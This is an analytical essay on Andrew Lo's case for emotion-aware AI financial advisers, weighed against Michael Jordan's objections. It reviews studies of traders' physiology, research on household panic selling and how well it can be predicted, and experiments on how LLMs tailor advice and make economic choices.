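# Andrew W. Lo on emotion, investor behavior and AI financial advisers that understand people

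## Lo's case for modeling human irrationality, and the case against it

Andrew W. Lo is a financial economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he directs the Laboratory for Financial Engineering. MIT Sloan's *Andrew W. Lo* lists evolutionary models of investor behavior and the use of AI in financial advice among his interests. American Banker's *What an MIT professor learned by monitoring traders' emotions* describes how, for some of his studies, he has strapped sensors to traders to track their pulse and temperature when markets fall sharply. He also cofounded the investment firm AlphaSimplex and was its chief investment strategist when he began making his case about machine advice.

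Lo thinks software that gives financial advice needs a working model of how people feel and how they go wrong, because without one, even excellent software will give advice that a frightened client ignores. Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist, raised the main objection in 2019. He thinks modeling human error is a reasonable scientific aim but probably a poor way to improve decisions. He also thinks no company can, or should, gather enough data to know what a person wants.

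### The textbook investor and the real one

Standard financial theory starts from an investor who knows what she wants, uses the available information correctly and picks the portfolio that serves her best. In a simple textbook version, her choice comes down to one line:

*share of wealth in stocks = expected extra return on stocks ÷ (aversion to risk × variance of returns)*

The extra return is how much more she expects stocks to earn than cash, and the variance is the square of the volatility, the typical size of the yearly swings. If she expects an extra return of 5 percent, volatility is 20 percent (a variance of 0.04), and her risk aversion is 2.5, she puts half her money in stocks. The formula doesn't include fear or the losses she has already taken.

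A behavioral bias is a systematic departure from the choices a consistent, well-informed decision-maker would make. Unlike random errors, which tend to cancel out, a bias pushes choices in the same direction each time, so an observer may be able to predict it. The most important bias here is the tendency to sell after prices fall and buy after they rise.

Irrational selling is harder to recognize than it sounds. If turmoil raises volatility from 20 to 30 percent and nothing else changes, then under the textbook formula an investor with half her wealth in stocks should cut that share to about 22 percent. Selling a good part of a portfolio in a crash can therefore be sensible, but the formula supports selling all of it only if she expects stocks to earn no more than cash.

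Lo explains why real investors depart from the textbook with the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis. On this theory, investors use rules of thumb shaped by evolution and experience, which work well in some environments and badly in others. Running from whatever has just hurt them often helps people survive, but the same reflex leads investors to sell stocks that are already cheap. Lo considers the older efficient market hypothesis, on which prices already reflect the available information, incomplete rather than wrong, according to Finadium's *Bloomberg*, a summary of a seminar he gave. Lo's theory matters for machine advice because it gives a reason to expect investors' errors to follow a pattern. It also gives a reason for caution, since a rule that ruins an investor in one market may be sound in the next.

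A robo-adviser is software that sets and rebalances a portfolio by fixed rules, based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. According to CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, these services use the client's data to build a low-cost portfolio of exchange-traded funds (baskets of securities that trade like a single share). Suppose a client has $100,000, half in stocks and half in cash, and stocks fall by a quarter. She now has $37,500 in stocks and $50,000 in cash, so the software buys $6,250 more of stocks to restore the even split. That trade is correct if her expectations have not changed, but she has just lost $12,500 and is watching the news, and the purchase may lead her to close the account.

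Newer advisory tools use large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from text and answer in ordinary language. The law already sets standards for human advisers. A fiduciary duty requires an adviser to act with care and put the client's interests first. Suitability requires that a recommendation fit the client's whole situation, including her willingness and financial capacity to bear risk. In an interview reported by MIT News, Lo said his eventual goal is an AI adviser that is "a true fiduciary" and also meets emotional needs.

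### How the argument runs

Lo likes to begin with the story of a man who kept his money in cash for seven years. At a conference in 2015, an audience member thanked him for saying that investors cannot be expected to do nothing in a crash, and that getting out is sometimes right. The man had sold all his stocks by the end of October 2008, and he asked Lo whether it was safe to get back in. Over those seven years, the S&P 500 index of large American companies earned 14 percent a year, according to the excerpt from Lo's essay in Augusta Metros' *Emotions and Investing* (2016). That return would have turned $100 into about $250.

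Lo blames the damage on the man never going back, not on the sale itself. He tells a similar story in a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, a program of MIT's computer science laboratory, but there the man is a former student, the year is 2013 and the wait is five years. The two stories may be about different men. Either way, the anecdote illustrates a mechanism but isn't evidence of how common it is.

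A mutual fund can do well while its investors do worse, if they buy after it has risen and sell after it has fallen. WealthTrack's *Andrew Lo* (2014), the page for a broadcast interview, reports research from Morningstar and the Bogle Financial Markets Research Center on the size of this gap over 15 years. Investors in funds of large growth companies trailed their own funds by about 2.5 percent a year, and investors in bond funds by 1.8 percent. In a fund that earned 8 percent a year, a gap of 2.5 points would leave an investor with $223 after 15 years instead of $317 for each $100 invested. But the gap measures bad timing whatever the cause, so it includes people who sold in a recession because they had lost their jobs as well as people who panicked.

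But if a good part of the damage does come from people's reactions, a better portfolio algorithm will not prevent it, because the client still decides whether to keep the portfolio. "Robo advisers don't do emotion," Lo wrote in the essay that Augusta Metros excerpts. He thought this was why driverless cars were already more successful than the best robo-advisers. He considered investing the more complicated task, and managing the emotions in it perhaps the greatest open challenge in financial technology. His evidence was the market rout of August 2015, when so many nervous customers telephoned the fund company Vanguard that it drafted volunteers from across the firm to answer them. The calls show that investors wanted something a portfolio could not give them, but not that the callers would have sold.

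An early version of ChatGPT gave Lo a neater example. As he recounts in the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast, he asked it what to do after losing a quarter of a retirement portfolio, and among its suggestions was dollar-cost averaging, the practice of investing a fixed sum at regular intervals. That is respectable advice for many people. Lo's complaint was that it asked someone who had just taken a heavy loss to put in more money while prices fell, and so took no account of the person's emotional state. (A later version gave an answer he thought "spot on," though this was one question with one judge.)

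So the adviser needs to forecast what the client will do and base its advice on that forecast. Some invented numbers show how this could change a recommendation. Suppose a bold portfolio earns 7 percent a year for a client who keeps it, a cautious one earns 5 percent, and a client who sells either one in a crash ends up with 1 percent. Software designed for clients who never sell would recommend the bold portfolio. But if this client has a 40 percent chance of selling the bold portfolio in a crash and a 5 percent chance of selling the cautious one, her average return is 4.6 percent with the bold portfolio and 4.8 percent with the cautious one. The better choice depends on how accurate those estimates are. If her chance of selling the bold portfolio is really 25 percent, it averages 5.5 percent and is the better choice.

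Changing the portfolio is only one countermeasure. A reassuring conversation at the right moment or a delay before a large sale might do more. All of these require the software to anticipate the error.

Lo calls algorithms of this kind "artificial stupidity". They reproduce how people actually behave, errors included, so that the errors can be countered. They are meant to predict a client's panic, much as a crash-test dummy breaks where a driver would so that engineers can redesign the car. The name can wrongly suggest an adviser that panics along with its client.

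### From "artificial stupidity" to "artificial emotion"

The phrase was public by May 2, 2014, when WealthTrack broadcast its interview. Lo and his colleagues at MIT had jokingly given the name to a project on why investors make mistakes, and at the time they hoped to correct those mistakes inside portfolios. The following year, he applied the idea to financial technology in general in a paper for a June 2015 conference of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper was published as Lo (2017), *Moore's Law vs. Murphy's Law in the Financial System*. Its title refers to the relentless growth of computing power (Moore's law) and the rule that whatever can go wrong will go wrong (Murphy's law). Lo proposes building technology that adapts to "the foibles in human behavior" until it becomes "foolproof and invisible to the human operator," as satellite navigation did for people who could not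 read paper maps.

That is more a principle than a design. The article promises examples, but none of those it works through is a model of a frightened investor. They concern margin rules at exchanges, the complexity of the legal code and the sharing of confidential data between banks.

Lo applied the idea to individuals again in the essay with the man in cash, which ran in the Wall Street Journal. MIT's *News & Media*, a list of Lo's press coverage, gives its title as *Imagine If Robo Advisers Could Do Emotion* and its date as 2016. Lo wrote that "artificial emotion," a kinder name for what he had proposed in 2014, should come before artificial intelligence. He meant algorithms, not machines with feelings, that capture human behavior accurately enough to support what MIT News quotes him as calling "countermeasures to protect us from ourselves."

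According to the summary above Lo's column *Why robo-advisers need artificial stupidity*, written for the trade publication Risk.net, smarter algorithms cannot yet stop people from making bad investment decisions. The column opens with the daily headlines about initial coin offerings, which suggests it was written in 2017 or 2018. The abstract of the Brower Center lecture *Artificial Stupidity* contains perhaps his most concise statement of what finance still lacks, which is an understanding, precise enough to program, of how people actually behave rather than how they should.

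By 2019 Lo had extended the claim from investors to everyone who uses a computer. In a commentary for the *Harvard Data Science Review*, he argued that modern AI is "too powerful a set of tools" to entrust to *Homo sapiens*, a species whose present surroundings differ greatly from those of the Ice Age. The commentary, which applied the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis to this wider group, drew a reply.

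### Jordan's objection

Lo's piece was one of 11 comments on an essay by Jordan in the journal's first issue. According to Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), Jordan mainly argued that the label "artificial intelligence" misleads people into thinking about humanlike minds, when the systems it describes learn from data to make predictions. In his reply to the comments, Jordan counted Lo as one of only two commentators who did not share his framing.

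Jordan's mildest objection is to the name. He says it is "perfectly reasonable" to design software around human frailty so that people decide better, but that researchers in human-computer interaction have done this for years. He calls it intelligence augmentation, the use of computers to extend human abilities, and offers "stupidity mitigation" as an alternative label. Lo could accept all of this and give up only a claim to novelty.

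Jordan agrees with Lo that people cope badly with modern data, seeing patterns in noise and mistaking correlation for cause. But he doubts that modeling this weakness is the best way to avoid it. A scientist who fears false positives can guard against them with a good statistical test, without a theory of why the mind produces them.

A story in Jordan's original essay illustrates this point, though he tells it for another purpose. During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound showed white spots, an established marker for Down syndrome, and a geneticist put the risk at 1 in 20. The test that would settle the matter carried a risk of about 1 in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a decade-old British study that used a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the spots on the newer machine were probably noise. The couple declined the test and had a healthy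 daughter. Checking where the numbers came from protected them, and no model of how doctors or parents react to bad news would have supplied that check.

Finance has similar remedies. The WealthTrack page that announces Lo's project also includes advice for viewers to set up automatic rebalancing, which takes the decision away from frightened investors without any attempt to understand them. If crude devices like this provide most of the benefit, a psychological model of each client is an expensive way to get the rest.

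Jordan's last argument, which is not aimed at Lo in particular, is about how technology companies use data. He says they assume that the computer's job is to work out what users want by collecting as much data about them as possible. That works tolerably well for advertising, but in most of life preferences are "fine-grained, contextual, and in-the-moment," and no company can collect enough data to know them. People would not want a company to try, either, because it would have to get uncomfortably close to their private thoughts.

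Jordan illustrates his alternative with an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is harmless with a few users, but with many it causes a jam by sending everyone down the same road. To spread the traffic well, it would need information about who is in a hurry today, which no record of past trips contains. Jordan would instead let stretches of road bid for drivers, and let each driver decide on the spot how much a faster route is worth. People in a hurry would pay, others would save their money for another day, and nobody would have to model the drivers. His first essay had alluded to microeconomics, and he had hoped that Lo, a financial economist, would pick up on it, but Lo wrote about modeling human frailty instead.

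### What Lo's premises can answer

Except where Lo's own words come in, the replies here are inferences from his premises.

The best of these arguments is against the market alternative. Jordan's mechanism works because a driver who pays for the fast road really is in a hurry, so the choice in the moment reveals the preference. The man in cash also had a market where he could express his preference at any moment by selling, and in October 2008 he did. A system that respects in-the-moment choices would have promptly carried out his order and treated it as evidence that he preferred cash. If emotion distorts a choice, the choice is poor evidence of what the person wants, and a market will pass the distortion on.

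This reply leaves Lo needing another way to determine what the client wants. He could use the plan she made when she was calm, but someone who answered a questionnaire bravely in a good year and could not sleep in a bad one may have discovered that she dislikes risk more than she thought. Calling it a bias when she sells in a crash assumes that her calm answer was the true one. The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis explains where a rule of thumb comes from and when it fails, but not which of a person's conflicting wishes an adviser should serve.

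Lo can answer the charge that modeling is unnecessary by pointing out that an automatic rule helps only while the client leaves it on. Robo-advisers already rebalance automatically, but their clients can still sell everything, so someone has to predict when a client will override the rule. A designer could instead avoid forecasting by imposing the same waiting period on every client's large sales. Whether a personal model would work better than a uniform waiting period is an empirical question that Lo's argument doesn't settle.

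The claim that companies cannot know enough about what people want seems weaker for financial advice than for restaurants or roads. For Lo's purpose, an adviser mainly needs to know how likely a client is to abandon her plan under stress, not everything she wants. Jordan was also writing in 2019 about systems that infer preferences from collected records, whereas a client can tell an LLM directly that she is frightened tonight and why.

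Even that single quantity is hard to estimate, however, and the problem is the false positives Jordan worries about. Lo says in the MIT CSAIL Alliances podcast that 4 to 5 percent of households sell all their stocks when the market falls by more than a quarter. If a model caught 80 percent of these sellers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else, then among 1,000 clients, 50 of them sellers, it would flag 40 people who were going to sell and 95 who were not. The 95 would lose nothing if the countermeasure were a friendly message, but a safer portfolio would cost them some return every year to guard against a panic they would never have had. So Lo's program looks strongest where the countermeasure does little harm to people flagged by mistake and is easy to reverse.

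Lo's premises help least with privacy. The "precision indexes" in the Finadium summary, investment portfolios tailored to one person, would draw on income, expenses, age, health, tax bracket and risk preferences, and a model of that person's fears would need more. Lo shares the worry. In the podcast he calls for a law that protects financial data as HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protects medical records. His 2017 article also describes cryptographic methods that compute a total across many parties while keeping each party's figure secret. These methods might let researchers learn how investors in general behave without seeing anyone's account, but an adviser still has to know the particular client. The law Lo proposes would not meet Jordan's objection either, since Jordan would rather the companies did not collect the data at all. Their 2019 exchange also leaves another problem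 unresolved. A forecast of when a client will panic is as useful to someone who wants to sell her something as to someone who wants to calm her down, and although fiduciary duty forbids the first use, the temptation remains.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. The first question is how emotion affects traders and investors, because if fear and excitement do little harm to financial decisions, or do it in no particular pattern, there is nothing for artificial stupidity to predict. The second is whether a machine can understand a client's circumstances and state of mind. Jordan doubted any company could manage this, but Lo thinks LLMs have brought it within reach. Even a machine that understood the client perfectly would still have to guide her well, toward her own goals and without regard to anyone else's commission.

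## What emotion does to traders and investors

Professional traders are a hard test of the idea that emotion sways financial decisions. Their employers train them, pay them for results and fire those who lose too much, so they should be the people least likely to trade on emotion.

### Arousal on the trading floor

In *The Psychophysiology of Real-Time Financial Risk Processing* (2001; journal version 2002), Lo and Repin attached six sensors to each of ten traders at a large financial institution in Boston. (Psychophysiology is the study of mental states through bodily signals.) The traders dealt in currencies and interest-rate derivatives, in a unit where the average trade was worth $3 million to $5 million. Each wore the sensors for one session of 49 to 83 minutes while trading as usual. Four sensors measured palm sweat, pulse in a finger, breathing and skin temperature. The other two measured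 muscle activity in the jaw and forearm, so that Lo and Repin could discard readings distorted by talking or typing.

Meanwhile, software recorded the prices each trader was following, second by second. Lo and Repin searched these records for moments that traders say demand attention. A "deviation" was a price unusually far from its average for the session, a "trend reversal" was a price crossing its own five-minute average, and a "volatility event" was a five-minute stretch in which prices swung much more or much less than in the previous five minutes. They also applied the first two definitions to the gap between buying and selling prices, and the first to returns. They then compared the traders' physiological readings around each event with readings from randomly chosen stretches without events.

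The traders had more electrodermal responses, which are brief jumps in skin conductance caused by sweating, around price deviations than in quiet stretches. The p-value was 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about four times in a thousand. Volatility events were associated with changes in the strength of the blood pulse (p = 0.002), but not with any reliable change in average heart rate.

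Lo and Repin also split the traders into five veterans and five with low or moderate experience. Leaving volatility aside, each group provided 40 comparisons. Eleven were significant at the 5 percent level for the less experienced traders and two, the number expected by chance, for the veterans. The veterans may still react to small price moves, because they supplied only about 230 deviation events, compared with about 740 for the less experienced traders, and a weaker reaction can reach significance when there are more events. The result for volatility is easier to trust because both groups reacted to it.

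Lo and Repin studied only ten traders and called their findings "suggestive and promising, not conclusive." Their sensors also could not distinguish fear from other kinds of arousal, since palms sweat when someone concentrates or gets ready to act. A larger sample would not have fixed this. The institution kept its traders' profits confidential, so nobody could check whether the most reactive traders made or lost money. Lo and Repin nonetheless wrote that emotion is "a significant determinant of the evolutionary fitness of financial traders," which no study could establish without profit data.

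Two decades later, Lo returned to the trading floor with better equipment. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing*, put wristbands on 55 traders at a global institution for five working days each, six to eight hours a day. They combined 11 features of heart rhythm, blood pulse, sweating and skin temperature into one number, which they called psychophysiological activation:

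*activation = √[(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)]*

Here *y* is the list of current readings, *μ* is the trader's average for each measure so far that day, and *Σ* records how much the readings vary and how far they move together. The formula, known as the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the body as a whole is from its usual state without counting the same change twice. Suppose heart rate and sweating are both two standard deviations above average. Activation is 2.8 if the two normally move independently, but 2.1 if they have a correlation of 0.8, because one then mostly repeats the information in the other.

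However, the distance doesn't show whether a reading is above or below average. A heart rate far below average raises the score as much as one far above it, so a trader who grows unusually calm after lunch could count as activated. Singh and colleagues interpret the score as excitement, stress or irritation, but the formula alone can't support that interpretation.

Activation was highest 15 to 25 minutes after a trade, with a smaller peak about five minutes before. More experienced traders had lower activation on average (p = 0.01). The number and size of a trader's transactions made no clear difference. The team used a Granger causality test to check whether recent moves in a price index helped to predict the next minute's change in a trader's activation. Two indexes of the cost of insuring against corporate defaults had 22 and 19 significant links, while six other market measures had between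 three and seven each. Most of the study's 242 trader-days showed no link. Singh and colleagues call these effects causal, but the test only shows that one series helps to forecast another. News that moved the index and also prompted phone calls would produce the same result.

Interviews with 14 of the traders helped explain the numbers. Confirming that a trade has gone through correctly and seeing its effect on profits usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, which would account for the late peak. Twelve of the 14 said they were typically most activated when their results showed losses or fluctuated. But traders also mentioned busy schedules, managerial duties and looking forward to social events after work. The wristband recorded activation from all these sources without distinguishing between them, and the study did not test whether activated traders made better or worse decisions.

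### Whether strong feelings cost money

Lo had tried to answer that question with people who were willing to disclose their results. For *Fear and Greed in Financial Markets*, Lo, Repin and Steenbarger (2005) recruited 80 volunteers from a five-week online course for day-traders, people who buy and sell within the day for their own accounts. Each evening, the volunteers reported their profit or loss and rated how well 42 adjectives, such as "content" or "jittery," described their mood. The course ran through July and early August 2002, while American stocks fell more than 20 percent. Many volunteers dropped out, some saying they were frustrated with trading, and only 33 completed the final questionnaires.

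Traders felt better on days when they made money, and mood followed profits more closely among the worst traders. The correlation between pleasant mood and the day's result was 0.52 in the bottom third by profits and 0.32 in the top third. For unpleasant mood, the correlations were −0.46 and −0.39. Lo and colleagues concluded that intense emotional reactions to gains and losses hurt performance, but conceded that the gap between the thirds was too small to be conclusive.

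Even a bigger gap would not show whether strong feelings led to bad trading or the reverse. The volunteers rated their moods after the day's trading, and someone whose savings are disappearing has more reason to mind each new loss. The people most upset by losses may also have been the first to drop out, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The team also looked for a personality type suited to trading, but none of the five traits on a standard questionnaire (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) correlated significantly with performance. Perhaps people of many temperaments can learn to trade, but the small and varied sample could also have hidden a real pattern. Lo and colleagues cite a study of 118 professionals at investment banks in which the successful ones tended to be emotionally stable introverts who were open to new experiences.

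Other researchers have found that strong feelings need not hurt performance. LeCompte, in *Anger Management Training for Traders?*, summarizes a 2007 study of 101 people in a 20-day stock-trading simulation. Those who did best felt strongly, but could also identify their negative emotions and keep them out of decisions about risk. But Goulart, Da Costa and colleagues (2013), in *Psychophysiological Correlates of the Disposition Effect*, found that people who sweated more were more prone to the disposition effect, the habit of holding on to losing investments and selling winning ones. That is nearly the opposite of panic selling. If arousal goes with holding losing investments in one setting and selling everything in another, an adviser can't tell which mistake to expect just from knowing that a client is aroused.

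### The patients who invested better

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues argue that sound judgment depends on emotion. *Emotional Engagement and Trading Performance* (Bossaerts, Fattinger and colleagues, 2024) describes their best-known evidence, a gambling game in which players repeatedly choose among options whose payoffs they have to discover. The worse options pay less on average, and their payoffs vary more. Healthy players learn to avoid these options and begin to sweat before choosing one. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, show no such reaction and keep choosing badly even when they know which options are worse.

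Damasio also worked with Shiv, Loewenstein and others on *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, a 2005 study that found the opposite. They gave each participant $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so each dollar invested returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13 percent chance of finishing with less than the original $20. The participants were 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 19 healthy people.

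| Group | Rounds invested | Invested after a loss | Invested after a win | Average final sum | Expected final sum with average luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 | $24.19 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 | $23.04 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 | $22.88 |

The last column follows from the rules of the game, because each investment adds 25 cents on average. It suggests that luck accounts for a good part of the difference in earnings. Compared with what their choices would earn on average, the patients with emotional damage earned more and the other patients earned much less. The choices are better evidence than the earnings. After losing a toss, healthy people invested only about 40 percent of the time, even though one toss doesn't affect the next. This reaction is probably the closest laboratory counterpart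 to an investor who sells because she has just lost money.

The patients with emotional damage, who excelled at this task, had all done badly in Damasio's gambling game. A simple explanation is that they were less afraid of losing in both. Less fear hurts when the risky options are bad and the player has to find this out, but helps when the risk is worth taking and the odds are known. Shiv and colleagues point to the same difference in what players knew, though they say it is unclear whether the brain handles the two situations differently. They also retell Damasio's story of a patient who drove safely across an icy patch where other drivers braked in panic and skidded. He remembered that he should not brake, and fear did not stop him from acting on that knowledge.

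An investor with a diversified portfolio and decades to wait faces something closer to the coin game, because stocks have historically rewarded people who kept taking the risk. But a fall in prices, unlike a losing coin toss, can carry information, and someone with all her money in one failing company ought to be alarmed. Losing emotion altogether would also do far more harm than good. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Baba Shiv*, Shiv stressed that emotions are not a bad thing overall and that brain damage of this kind harms people's lives.

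### Before the trade or after it

Timing may explain some of the conflict. Bossaerts and colleagues suspected that emotion helps when it anticipates a decision and hurts when it reacts to one. Lo and Repin had found similar bodily responses in the ten seconds before an event and the ten seconds after it, so their study could not separate the two. Sweating is too slow and lasts too long to show the order of events, so Bossaerts and colleagues relied mainly on heart rate.

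Researchers had groups of eight people trade an imaginary stock for 15 periods. The stock paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents at the end of each period and expired worthless after the last one, so it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less after each dividend. The participants knew this, but markets of this design reliably produce prices well above the true value. People whose heart rate changed before they placed orders at inflated prices earned significantly more than others, and people whose heart rate changed in response to their trades earned significantly less. These results survived a strict correction for the number of tests. They are still correlations across people, and understanding could explain both the heart rate changes and the profit, since a player who realizes that a price is absurd has good reason to feel something before trading at it.

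*Beta for Alpha* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a real market. The researchers used a headset to record the brain waves of 16 professional day traders in China over 9,544 trades. Their index of engagement divides the strength of fast waves, which go with alert effort, by that of slower waves, which go with relaxation or inward thought. The index began to rise about a minute before a trade, peaked as the trade went through and fell back quickly. Trades did better when the index rose more in the 30 seconds beforehand, but a high level throughout the day did not improve results and may have worsened them.

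Higher engagement was also associated with a smaller disposition effect. These traders held losing positions for about 60 seconds and winning ones for about 56. A one-standard-deviation rise in engagement cut the extra time on losers by four to five seconds, roughly the whole gap. The comparisons were within the same trader and the same hour, so differences in talent can't explain the results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually good opportunity still could, by raising both attention and profit. Engagement here means attention, not emotion, so an adviser can learn more from the result about when people think hard than about when they are afraid.

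### Who sells everything

Most of this evidence comes from people making trades minutes apart, whereas the man in cash whom Lo describes made one decision and kept to it for years. The best data on people like him come from *When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021), which Lo coauthored. It covers 298,556 households at one of the largest American brokerage firms from 2003 to 2015.

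The team counted a "panic sale" when a household's risky assets fell by at least 90 percent within a month and net sales came to at least half of their starting value. Someone whose $100,000 portfolio fell to $75,000 and who then sold everything would qualify. The label is misleading because the definition also covers households that sell in calm months, perhaps to buy a house or pay for an operation, so "liquidation" is a better word. The team uses "freaking out" for a liquidation in one of the ten months when liquidations were most common, which corresponds to panic selling in the usual sense. Those months include September 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed, and March 2009, when the market reached its bottom.

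About 0.1 percent of active households liquidated in an ordinary month, compared with 0.31 percent in October 2008, the worst month. Liquidations are therefore up to three times as common during sharp falls, but if the ordinary rate continued that October, a third of the month's sellers might have sold even without the fall. Over the 13 years, 9 percent of households liquidated at least once, and four-fifths of those did so only once.

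Lo's spoken figure of 4 to 5 percent of households in a steep fall is well above these numbers. The total for the 18 months from October 2007 to March 2009 is less than 3 percent, even if every month outside the ten had the highest rate possible. A looser definition would raise the total. A different sample might also raise it, because the team sampled only accounts still active at the end of 2015 and so missed people who had panicked and closed theirs.

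Investors who rated their own experience as excellent were twice as common among crisis sellers as among all investors, and those who rated their knowledge as excellent were slightly more than twice as common. Lo told MIT CSAIL Alliances that "maybe knowledge is a dangerous thing" when people are really reacting emotionally. But investors rated themselves when they opened their accounts, so overconfidence would explain the pattern equally well. People over 45, married people and people with several dependents also sold more often in crises. The paper also lists men, but about 95 percent of the records give no gender, and the difference in crises was not statistically significant.

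As the Adaptive Markets Hypothesis would suggest, whether the reflex to sell helped or hurt investors depended on the market. It also depended on how long they stayed out. Elkind and colleagues calculated what each portfolio would have earned if the household had held it until the date they returned to the market. Someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and returned after 15 months avoided a further loss of 17 percent. After about 34 months, that advantage was gone. For people who sold after the recovery began in March 2009, staying out was expensive.

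In 31 percent of cases, the household had not returned by the end of 2015, though some of these had sold only recently. Among those that did return, 58.5 percent were back within five months. Lo's man in cash, who stayed out for years, is not typical, but a large minority did something similar. For them the expensive error was failing to buy back, which a model that forecasts only the sale would not capture.

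### Predicting the sale

The team also trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict which households would liquidate in the following month. It used the households' demographics, portfolios and past trades, and recent market conditions. The network correctly identified 69.5 percent of the liquidations and 81.5 percent of the cases in which no liquidation occurred. The team built a simpler statistical model for comparison, in which market volatility, frequent trading within the day and heavy use of options were among the strongest predictors.

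Liquidations are so rare that, even at those rates, most of the network's alarms would be false. Among 100,000 households in an average month, about 131 liquidate. The network would flag 91 of them, but also about 18,500 households that would not liquidate, so only about one alarm in 200 would be correct. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more sellers. Averaged across all thresholds, about one alarm in 66 is correct, which is nearly 12 times better than guessing but still a weak reason to change someone's portfolio.

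The test was also easier than a real forecast. The team put each household in either the training data or the test data, but both sets covered the same months. When the network predicted what some households would do in October 2008, it had already learned from what others did that month. It can pick out which households were more likely to sell in crashes it has seen, but how well it would do in the next one is unknown.

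Elkind and colleagues say their data cannot show why investors panic sell, so the sellers may not have been afraid. A household that sold everything in October 2008 may have been terrified, short of cash after a layoff, or following a rule it had set years earlier to sell after a large loss. The brokerage record is the same in all three cases, but only the terrified household needs reassurance.

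## Whether language models understand the client

A client can tell an LLM why she wants to sell, which gives it an advantage over a program that uses only brokerage records. But this helps her only if the LLM then changes its advice in the right way.

### What Lo and Ross asked for

Lo works on this problem with Jillian Ross, a doctoral student in computer science at MIT. In *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, Lo and Ross (2024) proposed an adviser that would apply financial knowledge to a client's circumstances and respond to the client's emotional needs. When they asked ChatGPT whether to invest in the stock market now, it gave a disclaimer and sound general advice. They imagined a better model that would first ask clients about themselves.

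Financial knowledge seemed to be the easiest part. According to Vereckey's MIT Sloan article *Can generative AI provide trusted financial advice?*, Lo said in 2024 that ChatGPT came "remarkably close" to a passing standard on its own and reached it with a little extra financial material.

Tailoring was harder. In the conference slides *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, Ross (2024) wrote that LLMs usually default to one or two paragraphs of college-level prose in a neutral to positive tone. For tone, she proposed "sympathetic pattern matching", in which the software estimates the client's mood and matches it if it is moderate but leans the other way if it is extreme. A client giddy about a rising stock would get a sober reply, and a despairing one would get encouragement. The rule assumes that extreme moods are mistaken. But someone who is terrified because she has lost her job and has all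 her savings in the stock market may need to sell, and encouragement would push her to hold.

Lo also wanted to bring the language down to a high school level. In a later experiment, reported in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people discussed a financial misconception with an LLM that tried to correct it. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell by 54 points when the explanations matched people's self-rated financial sophistication. It fell by about 29 points less when the explanations were well below that level. Explanations above that level had no reliably different effect from matched ones. Financial sophistication isn't the same as reading level, but simplifying everything for everyone would probably make the explanations less convincing to some clients.

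Lo and Ross also wanted models to have humility and fairness. Humility meant recognizing what information was missing and collecting it before giving advice. Fairness meant giving the same advice to two clients who differ only in gender, but different advice to clients with different needs. For empathy, they suggested building specialized structures into the model, as the brain has regions for particular functions, instead of hoping that empathy would emerge as models grew. They offered this as a research agenda and did not specify how to build it. The plan was still in place in June 2026, when Woods, in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, described the adviser Lo plans to release free to the public as having modules for empathy, humility and fairness.

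### What kind of empathy the argument needs

In their 2024 article, Lo and Ross called LLMs "inherently sociopathic". They meant that LLMs imitate emotion by manipulating patterns in text, without a deep internal model of what other people feel and want. They thought this explained why LLMs sound glib, arguing either side of a question with equal ease and giving good and bad advice in the same pleasant tone.

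The comparison combines several abilities that don't always occur together. A con artist can sound kind and predict his victim's reactions very well while feeling nothing for him, and a devoted parent can still misjudge what a child will do. Lo's case for artificial stupidity depends on predicting the client's reactions. Sounding empathetic also matters, since a client who feels dismissed may stop listening, but the argument doesn't require the software to feel anything. Lo and Ross concede that many advisory tasks need no "empathetic internal modeling," and that standard portfolio mathematics reduces a client's emotions to one number for risk.

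The evidence that changed Lo's mind concerns the software's tone. Vereckey reports in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* that Lo became much more optimistic after GPT-5.2 appeared in December 2025, and that he now considers personalization "close, if not already there". When he repeated his question about losing a quarter of one's savings, the reply offered sympathy and suggested slowing things down before it gave any advice. That is better than a bare list of options, but the question describes a painful loss, so a model can open kindly without any insight into the person asking. A test of prediction would give the model many clients' histories, ask it which clients will sell, and compare its answers with what the clients did.

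Lo thinks it can be dangerous to feel understood by a language model. In the Harvard Griffin GSAS interview *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, he predicted that people will soon feel they can trust LLMs and warned that this feeling is no reason to trust them.

### How models behaved when they chose for themselves

Before testing whether models understand clients, Lo and his colleagues studied how models make economic choices themselves. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, games that economists use to study people. From each model's choices they estimated a utility function, a formula for how much the chooser values each outcome.

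The waiting game is the simplest. A model chose between $1,000 at a later date and a smaller sum now. The team asked each question 100 times and found the immediate sum at which the model switched from one option to the other half the time. They then fitted this curve to the switching points:

*value today = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)*

A larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 0.01 per month, $1,000 in five years is worth $625 today, and if *k* is 0.03, it is worth $357. Every model that qualified for the game was more impatient than the human subjects of earlier studies.

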